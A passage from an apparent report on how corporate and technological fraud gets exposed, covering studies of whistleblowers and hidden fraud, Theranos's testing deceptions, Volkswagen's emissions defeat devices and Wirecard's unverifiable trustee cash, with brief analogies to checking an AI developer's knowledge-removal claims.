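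Some of these people may have lost their jobs before they spoke up. In 29 percent of the named cases the whistleblower sued for wrongful dismissal, and the researchers could not tell whether the company had retaliated or the employee was taking revenge for an earlier dismissal. But the study includes only people who spoke up, and employees who expected the worst treatment probably stayed silent, so it may understate the danger that a typical employee would face.

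Without a formal reward, insiders also struggled to earn anything from what they knew. Ted Beatty, a former management trainee at the energy company Dynegy, tried to bet against its shares but stopped when he realised that insider-trading rules forbade it. He then offered information to a short seller and a newspaper, but neither paid him. The government would not hire him as a consultant, and a lawyer for shareholders gave him only a small contract.

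The penalty for auditors was losing the client. Of the 16 who exposed a client's fraud, eight lost that client around the same time. When somebody else outside management exposed the fraud, only about 15 percent of auditors lost the client, and the normal rate for large companies was about 5 percent. In most cases the company had dismissed the auditor. The researchers found no clear sign that exposing fraud brought audit firms new business to make up for the loss.

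Journalists who broke fraud stories did better. A year later, none of the 17 whose careers the researchers followed had moved to a worse job, compared with 12 percent of colleagues in similar positions.

Auditors exposed 6 percent of the frauds before the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 and 24 percent afterwards, while the SEC's share rose from 5 to 10 percent. The 24 percent figure rests on only about ten cases, so it is weak evidence of a large improvement in auditing. After the Act, auditors faced new rules and a greater risk of lawsuits, and they had seen Andersen collapse after a scandal. Dyck and colleagues could not separate these effects.

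The employees' share fell from 18 to 13 percent, even though the Act had given them new protection against retaliation. The researchers suggested that keeping a job does little to make up for hostile colleagues and lost promotions. Legal protection helps even less if the fraud bankrupts the employer.

### How much fraud nobody finds

Counts of exposed frauds leave out the ones that stay hidden. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?*, used the collapse of Arthur Andersen to estimate how many there are. About a fifth of large listed American companies had used Andersen as their auditor in 2001. After the Enron scandal, all of them needed a new auditor, and journalists, short sellers and investors had reason to suspect them. Old frauds at these companies became much more likely to come out.

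The estimate compares Andersen's former clients with other companies, and it needs two assumptions:

1. Before the collapse, Andersen's clients were as likely to commit fraud as other companies.
2. After the collapse, the extra scrutiny exposed every fraud at Andersen's former clients.

Suppose there are 1,000 companies in each group and 90 in each are committing fraud. Scrutiny exposes all 90 among the former Andersen clients, while ordinary checks expose 30 in the other group. An observer sees only the 90 and the 30. But if the two groups were equally dishonest, the observer can infer that the second group also had 90 frauds and that ordinary checks found a third of them. In general:

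*share of frauds normally detected = rate of exposed fraud at other companies ÷ rate of exposed fraud at former Andersen clients*

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies, counting frauds that began before December 2001 and came to light by the end of 2003. The simplest measure was securities fraud that an auditor helped expose. Their published totals imply seven such frauds among the former Andersen clients (2.0 percent) and 14 among the others (0.58 percent). Dividing 0.58 by 2.0 gives a detection rate of about 0.29.

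They repeated the calculation with three broader measures. It gave 0.34 for corrections to published accounts that went beyond clerical mistakes, 0.47 for all securities fraud lawsuits, and 0.52 for SEC enforcement cases. Their preferred figure combines the first two measures, because new auditors were most likely to catch those problems. That figure is 0.33, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 0.45, which means that about two out of three frauds normally stay hidden.

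In an average year between 1998 and 2005, 3.39 percent of large companies were committing a securities fraud that somebody later exposed. The last step is to divide this share by the detection rate of 0.332 to account for fraud that nobody exposed. This gives an estimate of about 10 percent of large companies, with an interval from 7 to 14 percent.

This calculation takes the 3.39 percent from securities lawsuits in general, but the detection rate from accounting problems that auditors can find. Using the lawsuits' own detection rate of 0.47 would reduce the estimate to about 7 percent. The researchers preferred the lower rate because they thought that the extra scrutiny had missed many frauds outside the accounts, such as secret price fixing, and that 0.47 was therefore too high.

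If the second assumption is wrong in this way, fraud is even more common than they estimated, so they describe their result as a lower bound. Their estimate could instead be too high if the first assumption is wrong. If Andersen's clients were more dishonest than other companies, that would partly explain why more frauds were exposed among them, and less fraud would be hidden elsewhere.

The researchers looked for signs of such a difference. Between 1998 and 2000, Andersen's clients had no more exposed frauds than other companies, but this is weak evidence if Andersen was worse at finding them. Statistical scores that estimate the risk of manipulation from a company's published figures are more informative because they do not depend on anyone having caught a fraud, and they did not show greater risk among Andersen's clients either. They also repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when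 the special scrutiny had faded, and found no statistically significant difference between the groups.

The results were less stable for the 21 frauds that auditors had exposed. When the researchers left out communications and transport companies, the detection rate for these frauds rose from 0.29 to 0.59. The rate for corrected accounts, which is based on 168 cases, barely changed. The evidence that a large share of fraud stays hidden is therefore stronger than the evidence that the share is exactly two-thirds.

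Dyck and colleagues estimated that fraud cost shareholders $254 billion in 2004 and that complying with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 cost companies at most $19.9 billion a year. By these estimates, the Act would have paid for itself if it had reduced the share of companies committing fraud from 10 to 9 percent. They could not say whether it had, and even a precise figure for hidden fraud would not show how much fraud the Act prevented.

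### Why a survey of fraud examiners gives different figures

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for fraud investigators, regularly asks its members about cases they have worked on. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories, which members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. Tips uncovered 43 percent of the cases, internal audit 15 percent, management review 13 percent, and external audit only about 2 percent.

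Slightly more than half of the tips came from employees, so employees' tips exposed roughly a quarter of all the frauds. Many of the other tips came from customers and suppliers. The share of frauds exposed by tips has been steady, and ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2024* (2024) reports the same 43 percent.

External auditors appear to do much worse in the ACFE survey than in the study of large companies, but the two cover very different cases. About 90 percent of the ACFE cases involved employees stealing or misusing an employer's money or property, and the median loss was $104,000. In the study of large companies, shareholders had accused the company itself of misleading them. A company with $750 million in assets could lose $104,000 to a dishonest employee without making its accounts materially wrong, and external auditors do not design their tests to catch a theft of that size. The frauds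 they did find in the ACFE survey were usually larger, with a median loss of more than $300,000.

Managers also have different motives in the two kinds of case. An employer that is losing money to a thief wants to catch the thief, and its supervisors, internal auditors and spending reviews all help to do so. Whistleblowers in the ACFE survey who did not use a formal reporting system most often told their direct supervisor. Telling a supervisor makes sense when someone is stealing from the warehouse, but it is much less promising when senior managers are responsible for the false accounts, as Jeffrey McMahon discovered when he took his complaint about Enron's partnerships to the company's president.

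Auditors found a larger share of frauds in earlier surveys. Journal of Accountancy's *Tip Your Hat to Tipsters* (2007) reported that external audits detected 12 percent of the frauds in a survey of 1,134 cases, and tips detected 34 percent. That survey covered only American cases, and some companies named more than one method of detection, so the fall from 12 to 2 percent does not show that auditors have become worse at finding fraud.

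ACFE also asks for opinions about the total cost of fraud. The examiners in its 2026 survey estimated that organisations lose 5 percent of their revenue to fraud each year. In ACFE's *The Impact of Fraud At US Public Companies* (2025), the median estimate for a typical listed American company was 2.5 percent. Both figures are guesses by people with relevant experience. Neither survey could draw on an event like the collapse of Andersen to observe undetected fraud.

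The ACFE survey has its own selection problem, since it includes only detected frauds that an examiner investigated and chose to report. Only 6 percent of its cases involved false financial statements, so its finding that tips uncovered 43 percent of frauds mainly describes how employers catch people who steal from them. The false-statement cases had by far the highest median loss, though, at $1 million.

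## 2013–2016: Theranos and Volkswagen

Theranos, a Californian blood-testing company, and the carmaker Volkswagen misled people about what their machines could do, whereas Enron and WorldCom had falsified financial figures. These two later cases are closer to an AI developer's removal record, which is also a claim about how a technology performs. A bank can confirm a company's balance but not the accuracy of a blood test, so anyone checking that kind of claim has to learn how the company ran its tests or test the machine independently.

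### What Theranos claimed and what it used

Elizabeth Holmes founded Theranos in 2003. She wanted to run laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a pricked finger instead of drawing larger samples from a vein. Ramesh Balwani joined in 2009, became president, and ran the company with her.

In its complaint against Holmes and Theranos, the SEC (2018) alleged that Holmes told Walgreens in 2010 that Theranos's own analyser could perform about 90 percent of the tests that a large central laboratory offered, with results in less than an hour. (The complaint calls Walgreens "Pharmacy A".) Walgreens agreed to offer the tests in its shops.

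Theranos planned to use a new device called the miniLab, but it was not ready when the service opened in September 2013. The company instead used an older device, the Edison, which could run only immunochemistry tests, which use antibodies to measure particular substances in the blood. Holmes and Balwani had asked their engineers that July to modify analysers bought from other manufacturers so that Theranos could offer more finger-prick tests. The table shows how Theranos processed the tests on its menu, according to the SEC.

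| Method | Number of tests |
|---|---|
| Theranos's own Edison | 12 |
| Other makers' analysers, modified for finger-prick samples | about 50 to 60 |
| Standard laboratory equipment or outside laboratories | more than 100 |

Theranos used its own device, the Edison, for 12 of the more than 200 tests it advertised, or about 6 percent. Evidence from the criminal trials supports the same figure. According to the federal appeal court's amended opinion in *USA v. Holmes* (Nguyen, 2025), which summarised that evidence, Theranos had developed 300 tests for small samples but had only ever run 12 of them on the Edison.

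Theranos did not tell Walgreens about the other manufacturers' machines, and it staged misleading demonstrations for important guests. The guests gave blood in a room with an Edison or a miniLab, which then appeared to process the sample. The device was actually running a "null protocol", and staff secretly tested some of the samples on other manufacturers' machines.

In the summer of 2013, according to the SEC, Holmes had employees put rows of miniLabs in a room in the clinical laboratory and led Walgreens executives through it. Theranos never used a miniLab to test a patient's blood, and it processed patients' samples on other machines elsewhere. Like an auditor who works from the company's own list, the executives could check only the machines Theranos chose to show them.

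Theranos also fabricated outside approval. Holmes sent Walgreens reports that praised the device and carried the logos of Pfizer and other drug companies. She described the reports as independent validation, but later admitted that she had added the logos herself. Representatives of the drug companies testified that their companies had not validated the technology or approved the use of their logos. Walgreens or an investor could probably have discovered this by writing to Pfizer.

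### How the laboratory's checks failed

Theranos's staff regularly ran quality controls on the Edison, which gave them evidence that it was unreliable. In a quality control, the laboratory tests a sample that contains a known amount of a substance. A result outside an acceptable range means something is wrong with the device or the procedure.

Erika Cheung, who joined the laboratory straight after college, ran these controls. She testified that the Edison failed them in about one out of four cases. Staff did not test patients' blood on a device that had failed its control, but Cheung realised that switching to another device might not solve the problem.

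Suppose every Edison has the same fault and fails a control at random one time in four. If staff set aside each device that fails and try another, they have about a 98 percent chance of finding one that passes within three attempts (1 − 0.25³). The device that passes is no more accurate than the ones they set aside. A record that showed only the successful control before each batch of patient samples would be true, but it would leave out the high failure rate.

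Proficiency testing is a further check, in which an outside body sends a laboratory samples without saying what they contain and grades the laboratory's results. The laboratory has to handle these samples the same way it handles patients' samples, or the grade will apply to a procedure that isn't used for patients.

Mark Pandori, a former director of the Theranos laboratory, testified that the lab ran proficiency tests on other manufacturers' machines while it ran patients' samples on Theranos's own devices. Good grades on those tests could be genuine, but they would be evidence only about the other manufacturers' machines. Adam Rosendorff, another former director, testified that managers had been unwilling to do the proper proficiency testing that federal rules required.

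The laboratory also ran the same tests on both kinds of machine and got different results. Pandori said the differences did not look large and that it took an expert to see that they mattered. An outsider with these records might therefore have missed their importance.

Employees told Holmes and Balwani about the problems at the time, but the two dismissed the concerns or blamed something other than the device. Rosendorff said he had felt pressure to explain away questionable results when patients and doctors complained. Employees who took such concerns outside the company would have risked the kind of retaliation that Dyck and colleagues documented.

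### The inspection and the voided results

In October 2015 John Carreyrou of the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing an investigation of Theranos that questioned the company's testing methods and what its technology could do (Duffy and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*). According to Nguyen, news reports in late 2015 also revealed struggles inside the laboratory, which outsiders would have found hard to observe.

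The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that oversees blood-testing laboratories, sent inspectors to Theranos in late 2015. In a later letter, quoted by the trade publication Dark Daily (2016), CMS called the visit a "recertification and complaint survey", which implies that it was following up at least one complaint as well as doing a routine review. The visit was unannounced, so Theranos had less opportunity to prepare a display than it had before the Walgreens tour.

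On 25 January 2016 CMS sent Theranos a list of deficiencies. They fell into five areas, according to KQED's *WSJ How Theranos Put Patients in Immediate Jeopardy*. CMS judged that those in haematology, which covers tests of blood cells and clotting, put patients in "immediate jeopardy", meaning that serious injury, harm or death was likely. The agency released its covering letter, which showed how serious the problems were, but at first withheld the detailed findings.

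The Edison could run only immunochemistry tests, so the haematology finding was probably not about it. The inspectors did find quality-control failures on both the Edison and the modified machines. But they were examining how the laboratory worked, and poor laboratory practice can produce bad results even from a good device. Holmes's lawyers later argued that the CMS report contained no finding on whether Theranos's technology was accurate.

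Stronger evidence about the Edison came from Theranos's attempt to respond to the CMS inspection. In early 2016 the company appointed a new laboratory director, Kingshuk Das, who worked almost entirely on that response. The laboratory reviewed its quality-control data for 2014 and 2015. Das also examined the reports meant to validate each test and the distribution of patients' results.

The review concluded that problems might have affected every result the laboratory had reported from an Edison. Das considered the device unsuitable for patients and told Holmes that the machines had apparently not worked properly "from the very beginning". Holmes attributed the poor results to failures in the laboratory's controls, but Das found this explanation unsatisfying.

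Theranos then voided every patient result from the Edison. Holmes's lawyers called this a precaution, but the trial judge let the jury hear about it, and the appeals court read his ruling as an implicit finding that the company had not acted voluntarily. Theranos had held the data behind the review for up to two years, much as Enron had held the proof about Chewco.

On 18 March 2016, CMS told Theranos that its response to the inspection was not acceptable evidence that the company had corrected the deficiencies. Theranos closed its clinical laboratories later that year.

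### Why a financial audit would not have tested the device

Theranos was privately held, so US rules requiring listed companies to publish audited accounts did not cover it. An audit might have caught some of the financial lies. One investor testified that Holmes and Balwani had told him Theranos had earned $200 million from the Department of Defense. Theranos's corporate controller testified that the company had no revenue in 2012 or 2013 and lost $57 million and $92 million in those years. An auditor could have compared the claimed income with bank receipts or asked the department to confirm it.

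The forecasts were even less accurate. Another investor received documents that projected a profit of $230 million by the end of 2015, but Theranos reported less than $2 million in total income to the tax authorities in 2015. An audit of past accounts would not have covered that forecast, but accurate figures for earlier years would have made it much less plausible.

None of this work would have tested the accuracy of the Edison. At the end of 2013, for example, Walgreens agreed to pay part of a $100 million "innovation fee" early. An auditor could have found the contract, traced the payment to Theranos's bank account and confirmed both with Walgreens, and all this evidence would have been genuine. But according to the SEC, Walgreens would not have agreed to pay early if it had known that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' analysers.

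### The fraud cases against Holmes and Balwani

The SEC charged Theranos, Holmes and Balwani in March 2018 with raising more than $700 million from investors through fraud. Theranos and Holmes agreed to settle, and Holmes gave up majority voting control and accepted a penalty, according to the SEC's *Theranos, CEO Holmes, and Former President Balwani Charged With Massive Fraud* (2018).

Federal prosecutors also brought criminal charges. A jury convicted Holmes on four counts related to defrauding investors, acquitted her on the counts related to patients, and could not agree on three others. A jury in a separate trial convicted Balwani on all 12 counts, including those related to patients. The judge sentenced Holmes to 135 months in prison and Balwani to 155 months, and ordered them to repay $452 million.

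The convictions for defrauding investors rested on more than evidence that the Edison was inaccurate. Prosecutors also presented evidence that Holmes and Balwani had lied about Theranos's finances, its use of other manufacturers' machines, its work for the military and its approval by drug companies. Nguyen noted that proving these other lies did not require Das's evidence about the device.

The appeal court upheld the convictions and sentences in February 2025 and refused Balwani a rehearing that December. The Supreme Court has since declined to hear his appeal (Field, *Justices Won't Hear Ex-Theranos Exec's Conviction Challenge*, 6 October 2026). Holmes has asked President Trump to shorten her sentence.

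### How Volkswagen's cars passed the official test

Car makers in the United States must show that their vehicles meet limits on exhaust pollution. NOx, a group of nitrogen oxides that harm air quality, is one of the hardest pollutants to control in diesel cars. In the official test, a technician drives the car on rollers in a laboratory and follows a fixed schedule of speeds while instruments measure the exhaust.

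The fixed schedule lets regulators compare cars fairly, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. The wheels turn while the car stays in one place, nobody needs to steer, and the speeds follow a published pattern. A modern car's computer already monitors much of the car's behaviour, so a manufacturer can program it to detect these signs.

Volkswagen's diesel cars had a second set of engine settings that the company intended to run only during certification tests, according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. The cars' software turned the emissions controls fully on when it detected a test and made them less effective in normal driving, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the federal regulator. Such software is a *defeat device* under American law, which prohibits it.

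The laboratory's measurements could be correct and still not show what the car emitted on the road, because Volkswagen's software ran the car in a different mode during the official test. Repeating the test more carefully would not have helped, since the software would have recognised the repeat as well.

### The road tests by West Virginia University

A small research project produced the first measurements that exposed the gap. The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, wanted to know how European diesel cars sold in the United States performed on the road. The instrument maker Horiba contacted engineers at West Virginia University about the project in November 2012, according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016). The engineers proposed a budget of about $194,000 with several options and received about $69,000. One of them, Thiruvengadam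 (2019), wrote that serendipity had played a major role.

*In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) reported tests of three diesel cars fitted with portable equipment that measured their exhaust as they drove. The team drove five set routes in California, which included motorways, city streets and a mountain road, and took one car nearly 4,000 kilometres on a trip between California and Washington State. The California Air Resources Board (CARB), the state's air-quality regulator, provided its laboratory for tests of two of the cars on rollers.

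The 2014 report did not name the manufacturers, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identified the two cars with high emissions as Volkswagens. The legal limit for NOx was about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

| Car | Method of reducing NOx | NOx on the five road routes | NOx in the laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen A | A trap that stores NOx and is cleaned regularly | 15 to 35 times the limit | 0.022 g/km |
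| Volkswagen B | Injection of urea into the exhaust | 5 to 20 times the limit | 0.016 g/km |
| Another maker's car | Injection of urea into the exhaust | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on the mountain road | Not tested |

Volkswagen A emitted about half the permitted amount in the laboratory and roughly 30 to 70 times its laboratory level on the road.

Thompson and colleagues had checked several ordinary explanations for high readings. Before the tests, they looked for fault codes in all three cars and found none. They started the road tests with warm engines, which should have reduced emissions because NOx usually rises after a cold start. The cars stayed under the limit in the laboratory even though that cycle included a cold start.

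Volkswagen A emitted between 19 and 90 percent more NOx while burning soot out of its particle filter. This could explain some of the variation between runs, but not emissions at 15 times the limit. The team also compared its portable equipment with the laboratory's measuring system. The third car stayed within the limit on most of the same routes, so the routes and instruments did not by themselves produce high readings.

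The measurements did not show that anybody had cheated, because a poorly designed control system might also work well in the laboratory and badly on the road. Thompson and colleagues suggested a technical reason for the extra NOx during filter cleaning and warned that their conclusions applied only to the three cars they had tested.

The choice of road also affected the results. On the long trip, Volkswagen B's emissions averaged about six times the legal limit, but they stayed below it on some flat stretches at a steady 120 kilometres per hour or so. An engineer who had tested the car only on a flat motorway could have concluded that it met the limit.

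### From road measurements to an admission

The West Virginia report appeared in May 2014. The university could publish a discrepancy, but it had no power to make Volkswagen explain it. CARB and the EPA demanded an explanation, and in September 2015 the company admitted using defeat devices. Thiruvengadam wrote that the ICCT initiated the project, the university investigated and CARB "carried the torch".

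On 18 September 2015, the EPA issued Volkswagen a notice of violation and California sent the company a separate compliance letter, as announced in the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The allegations covered about 482,000 cars from the 2009 to 2015 model years, according to Automotive Fleet's *VW, Audi Diesels Circumvented Clean-Air Regs* (2015). The EPA said the cars could emit up to 40 times the permitted amount of NOx in normal driving.

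Volkswagen disclosed much more than the university had found. Thompson and colleagues had measured two Volkswagens and had not identified the cause of their emissions. Volkswagen told the regulators that three generations of its diesel cars had the second set of engine settings, including 2015 models, which did not exist when the university did its tests.

### Testing the product and auditing the process

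The most important evidence at Theranos concerned the testing process: which machine had tested which sample, how often quality controls had failed, and where the laboratory had run its proficiency tests. Employees knew these things from their daily work, and CMS and Das could reconstruct some of them from the laboratory's records. An outsider with only a printed test result could not tell which machine had produced it.

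The West Virginia engineers tested three cars with portable instruments and compared the readings with a legal limit that Volkswagen had not set. They did not need an informant inside the company, and they never saw its software or internal documents. Retaliation and secrecy inside a company cannot block a test like this if outsiders can obtain the product.

Outsiders could also have tested Theranos's product. One patient received a positive HIV result from the company, and two later tests showed that she did not have the virus. A single mistake is weak evidence that the company's tests were unreliable, because every laboratory makes some errors. Doctors could have learned much more by taking two samples from each of many patients and sending one to Theranos and the other to an established laboratory.

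Walgreens had a simpler warning sign in the high percentage of its Theranos customers who were having blood drawn from a vein, even though Theranos's selling point was the finger prick. This was one reason Walgreens reduced the number of shops that would offer the service. The vein draws showed that Theranos's technology was doing less than promised, but they did not reveal which machines the laboratory was using.

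Theranos's investors also saw an apparent test of the product when they gave blood at a demonstration. But Theranos had chosen the room, the device and the procedure, so it could arrange the result. Regulators had designed the official emissions test, but Volkswagen knew the procedure in advance and could program its cars to recognise it. The road tests were more informative because the engineers chose the routes and drove the cars much as a customer would.

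A product test can show that a claim is false without showing which step, if any, somebody falsified. In May 2014, the high emissions readings from Volkswagen's cars could have come from hidden software, a genuine failure of the emission controls outside mild conditions, or an error in the original certification. Each explanation would have called for a different response. The regulators settled the question by making Volkswagen explain how its cars worked.

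The same difficulty would arise with a removal record. Suppose outside testers obtain dangerous instructions from a model after its developer has said it removed the knowledge. The developer's claim would be wrong, but the test would not show whether the removal had failed or a later training run had undone it. To find out, an investigator would need to see the developer's records or talk to the people who had worked on the model.

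## 2015–2020: Wirecard and Luckin Coffee

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported that trustees were holding €1.9 billion of its cash in Asian bank accounts. This was its most important claim, and it was much easier to test than claims about a blood analyser or a diesel engine, because a bank can check its own records to see whether an account exists. Journalists questioned Wirecard's accounts from 2015, but the accounting firm EY gave them clean opinions through the 2018 financial year. In June 2020, the banks said the supporting documents were not genuine. Luckin Coffee, a Chinese coffee chain, disclosed invented sales in April 2020, after outsiders had counted the customers in its shops.

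### How the partner firms' revenue became cash

Wirecard handled card payments for shops and websites and charged a fee on each payment. It said that in countries where it had no licence, partner firms processed payments for merchants it referred to them and shared the fees with it. Wirecard called this *third-party acquiring*. Most of this business supposedly went through Al Alam in Dubai, Senjo in Singapore and PayEasy in the Philippines, according to finanzen.at's *Urteil im Wirecard-Prozess in Sicht* (2026). An internal spreadsheet obtained by the *Financial Times* attributed to the three partners €541 million of Wirecard's 2016 revenue, just over half the total, and €290 million of its profit before interest, tax and depreciation, about 95 percent of the total.

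Prosecutors allege that Wirecard's managers invented this business. Markus Braun, who was chief executive until the collapse, says that it was real.

No customer pays for an invented sale, so unpaid bills pile up until an auditor asks about them. According to Wirecard's records, the company had promised to cover its partners' losses from refunds and card-network penalties, and a trustee held cash as security for that promise. The partners supposedly paid most of what they owed straight into the trustee's accounts, which explained why the money never reached Wirecard's own bank.

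KPMG's *Report Concerning the Independent Special Investigation* (2020) describes the paperwork behind the revenue. Wirecard's supervisory board, which oversees the managers of a German company, had hired KPMG, another accounting firm, to examine the allegations in the press. For 2016 to 2018 the investigators found a chain of documents:

1. A contract and a price schedule set out the fees.
2. Each quarter, the partner emailed Wirecard a statement of the card payments it had processed and the fees due. Wirecard recorded its revenue from this statement.
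3. Wirecard's staff compared the statement with the partner's own figures, and minutes of quarterly meetings preserved screenshots of them.
4. At the end of the year, the partner confirmed to EY how much it owed Wirecard.
5. The trustee confirmed the balance in its accounts, and Wirecard recorded the partner's debt as paid.

Suppose a partner's statement shows €20 million in fees, of which the partner keeps €5 million. Wirecard records €20 million of revenue, €5 million of costs and €15 million owed by the partner. The trustee's next letter gives a balance of €115 million, up from €100 million. Wirecard's accountants raise the cash figure by €15 million and mark the debt as paid. They have no list of payments to check, because the letter contains only the total. According to KPMG, Wirecard did make its entries this way, as a single sum that brought its books up to the trustee's figure.

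Each document made the previous one more believable. The contract provided a basis for the statement, the screenshots matched it, and the trustee's letter made it seem that somebody had paid. But all the evidence came from Wirecard, the partners or the trustee. An auditor could check every document without hearing from a merchant who had used the service or a bank that held the money.

The letters were the main evidence for the payments. Wirecard's books showed that the partners paid about €1 billion into the trustee's accounts from 2016 to 2018, but KPMG received no bank statements for these payments. Another €85 million went to accounts at Wirecard's own bank, where statements did show the payments. KPMG could therefore check only about 8 percent of the money against bank statements.

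KPMG did not conclude that the documents were forged. The evidence of forgery came later, when the Munich court showed the defendants sham contracts and forged account balances, finanzen.at reported.

### What outsiders found between 2015 and 2019

Dan McCrum, a reporter at the *Financial Times*, began a series of blog articles about Wirecard's accounting in April 2015. ESMA's *Fast Track Peer Review on the Application of the Guidelines* (2020) traces the first doubts about the partner business to this series. (ESMA is the European Securities and Markets Authority, which coordinates national market regulators.)

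Some of the best early evidence came from records that Wirecard did not control. In late 2015 Wirecard agreed to buy a group of Indian payment businesses for about €340 million. A year earlier, the main assets had been valued at €46 million. Filings in India also showed that auditors had qualified their opinions on the most important of these businesses, partly because they could not verify key totals. Anyone could compare the filings with Wirecard's announcement, although the price might have had an innocent explanation, such as a bidding war.

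Zatarra, a previously unknown research group, published a report in February 2016 that accused Wirecard of corruption, fraud, money laundering and involvement in illegal gambling. The short sellers who wrote it hid their names. Wirecard's shares fell sharply and later recovered.

The next important evidence came from Pav Gill, Wirecard's senior lawyer in Asia, who had investigated a colleague's report of forged contracts in Singapore in 2018. He left under pressure that autumn, taking documents with him, and gave them to the *Financial Times* after his mother contacted journalists. In January 2019 the newspaper reported on suspected fake and backdated contracts and on money that appeared to leave the company and return disguised as revenue. Wirecard had already commissioned an investigation from Rajah & Tann, a Singapore law firm, as Enron had commissioned one from its usual lawyers. That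 March, Wirecard announced that the firm had finished and that correcting the errors would change Wirecard's 2017 revenue by €1.5 million, about 0.1 percent.

The Singapore contracts were a small part of the problem. In March and April 2019 the *Financial Times* investigated the three partners. Its reporters looked for partner offices in Dubai and the Philippines and found that they were tiny or did not exist. They also obtained a list of 34 clients whose payments had supposedly gone through Al Alam, and tried to contact them. Eight had already closed when the documents showed them doing business in 2017, and another 15 said they had never heard of Al Alam.

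The spreadsheet also contained a warning sign that could be seen without any visits. It credited Al Alam with €173 million of profit on €4.2 billion of payments in 2016, a margin of about 4 percent. Wirecard's other payments that year, nearly €58 billion, produced about €134 million, or 0.2 percent. A partner in a difficult market might charge more, but merchants would need a good reason to accept fees that left Wirecard with almost twenty times its normal profit per euro processed.

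None of this proved that the cash was missing. In December 2019 the newspaper questioned whether Wirecard should count the money in the trustee accounts as cash, not whether the money existed.

### Why German regulators investigated the critics

At the time, Germany had two bodies that checked the accounts of listed companies. The Financial Reporting Enforcement Panel (FREP), a private body, examined the accounts first. BaFin, the public financial regulator, could take over if it had substantial doubts about FREP's work. BaFin also policed market manipulation.

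FREP had selected Wirecard's 2014 accounts for examination by rotation. In September 2016 a whistleblower wrote to the panel about the debts between Wirecard and its partners and included links to the 2015 articles. FREP closed the examination in December without finding an error. In the following years it did not examine Wirecard's accounts for 2015, 2016 or 2017. ESMA's review found that the press reports were reason enough to do so, and that FREP should have examined the whistleblower's claims more closely and been more sceptical.

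BaFin treated the accusations partly as a possible attack on Wirecard's share price. It investigated people who had bet against the shares around the time of the Zatarra report. In February 2019, two days after the first *Financial Times* article about Singapore, it opened a similar investigation. On 18 February it banned investors from taking new short positions in Wirecard for two months, and in April it filed a criminal complaint against several investors and two journalists. Munich prosecutors dropped the case against the journalists in September 2020, after Wirecard collapsed.

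Suspicion of the short sellers had some basis. They had published anonymously and stood to profit if the share price fell, and spreading false information to move a share price is illegal. Three days before the ban, BaFin also asked FREP to examine Wirecard's figures for the first half of 2018. But BaFin did not take over the examination, and it was not extended to the partner business until October 2019, which ESMA considered too late. FREP then decided to wait for KPMG's report. Even in May 2020, after KPMG had reported that it could not verify the partners' revenue, BaFin told FREP it had no substantial doubts about how the examination was going.

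ESMA's review covers only the supervision of accounts, so it does not judge the ban or the complaint. ESMA had in fact issued a favourable opinion on the ban when BaFin announced it. The review does identify several reasons for the weak response:

- BaFin and FREP disagreed about which of them should deal with suspected fraud.
- BaFin's accounting team sometimes did not know about critical articles, even when the shares had fallen sharply after publication.
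- Secrecy rules limited what the two bodies could tell each other.
- Some of BaFin's market-abuse staff had traded Wirecard securities, which created a possible conflict of interest.

BaFin also reported to the finance ministry so often and in such detail that the reviewers saw a risk of political influence, though they found no concrete evidence that the ministry had exerted any. A committee of inquiry in the Bundestag, the German parliament, published its own report in June 2021, criticising both the supervisors and EY.

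### What KPMG could not verify

KPMG worked on the special audit from the end of October 2019 until late April 2020. A special audit can go further than an annual one. KPMG tried to trace transactions back to their origin, and wanted the original card payments, the merchants' contracts and the bank statements of the trustee accounts. It did not accept documents that covered only Wirecard's dealings with its partners.

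KPMG received none of these for 2016 to 2018. The partners did not cooperate fully, and the trustee had ended its contract with Wirecard in late 2019 and no longer answered questions. Wirecard delivered some documents months late and repeatedly postponed interviews. Almost everything arrived as an electronic copy that KPMG could not authenticate. KPMG concluded that it could not determine whether the revenue existed.

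KPMG's attempt to check the 34 clients shows how an unverifiable explanation can block an investigation. Wirecard said the names were only labels, each covering a group of real merchants, and that it had kept old labels after the original client had gone. This could explain why some of the named companies had closed. KPMG asked for a key matching the labels to merchants for the years in question, but Wirecard did not provide one. Wirecard did supply a list of 33 companies for 2019, and KPMG found 32 of them in official registers. But the registers could not show whether those companies had ever sent payments through Al Alam.

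In April 2020 Wirecard supplied more than 200 million transaction records for December 2019. KPMG compared their totals with the partners' statements and found that they differed by at most 0.017 percent. It had not finished its analysis, but had so far seen nothing that made it seriously doubt the data. If prosecutors are right that the business was invented, the people who invented it could have made the records and statements agree. KPMG planned to ask merchants to confirm a sample of payments and to trace the fees to bank accounts, and these tests would have been harder to defeat.

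The investigators also checked where the money was supposed to be. Wirecard said that a new trustee, an Asian law firm, had taken over in December 2019 and moved the balances to two other banks. Copies of the account statements showed €1,000 going into each new account, followed by a very large transfer on 16 December. None of the statements mentioned Wirecard. On 4 March 2020 KPMG's staff visited the banks, and a branch employee at one of them told the visitors that the money belonged to Wirecard. Later that month EY received letters in which both banks appeared to say the same.

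KPMG still did not accept this as proof. It wanted a direct reply from the central department that handles such requests at each bank, rather than from a branch. The banks had not sent one by the time the report was due, which KPMG attributed to the spread of the coronavirus.

KPMG's report appeared on 28 April 2020. EY had seen a draft the day before and warned Wirecard that, on paper, KPMG had been unable to account for about half of the company's revenue and all its operating profit, according to ZDNet's *Auditor warned Wirecard KPMG report needed ‘context’ ahead of accounts scandal*. Wirecard instead told investors in *KPMG delivers report on special investigation* (2020) that KPMG had found no incriminating evidence of falsified accounts. This was misleading, because KPMG had lacked the evidence to decide whether the accounts were false.

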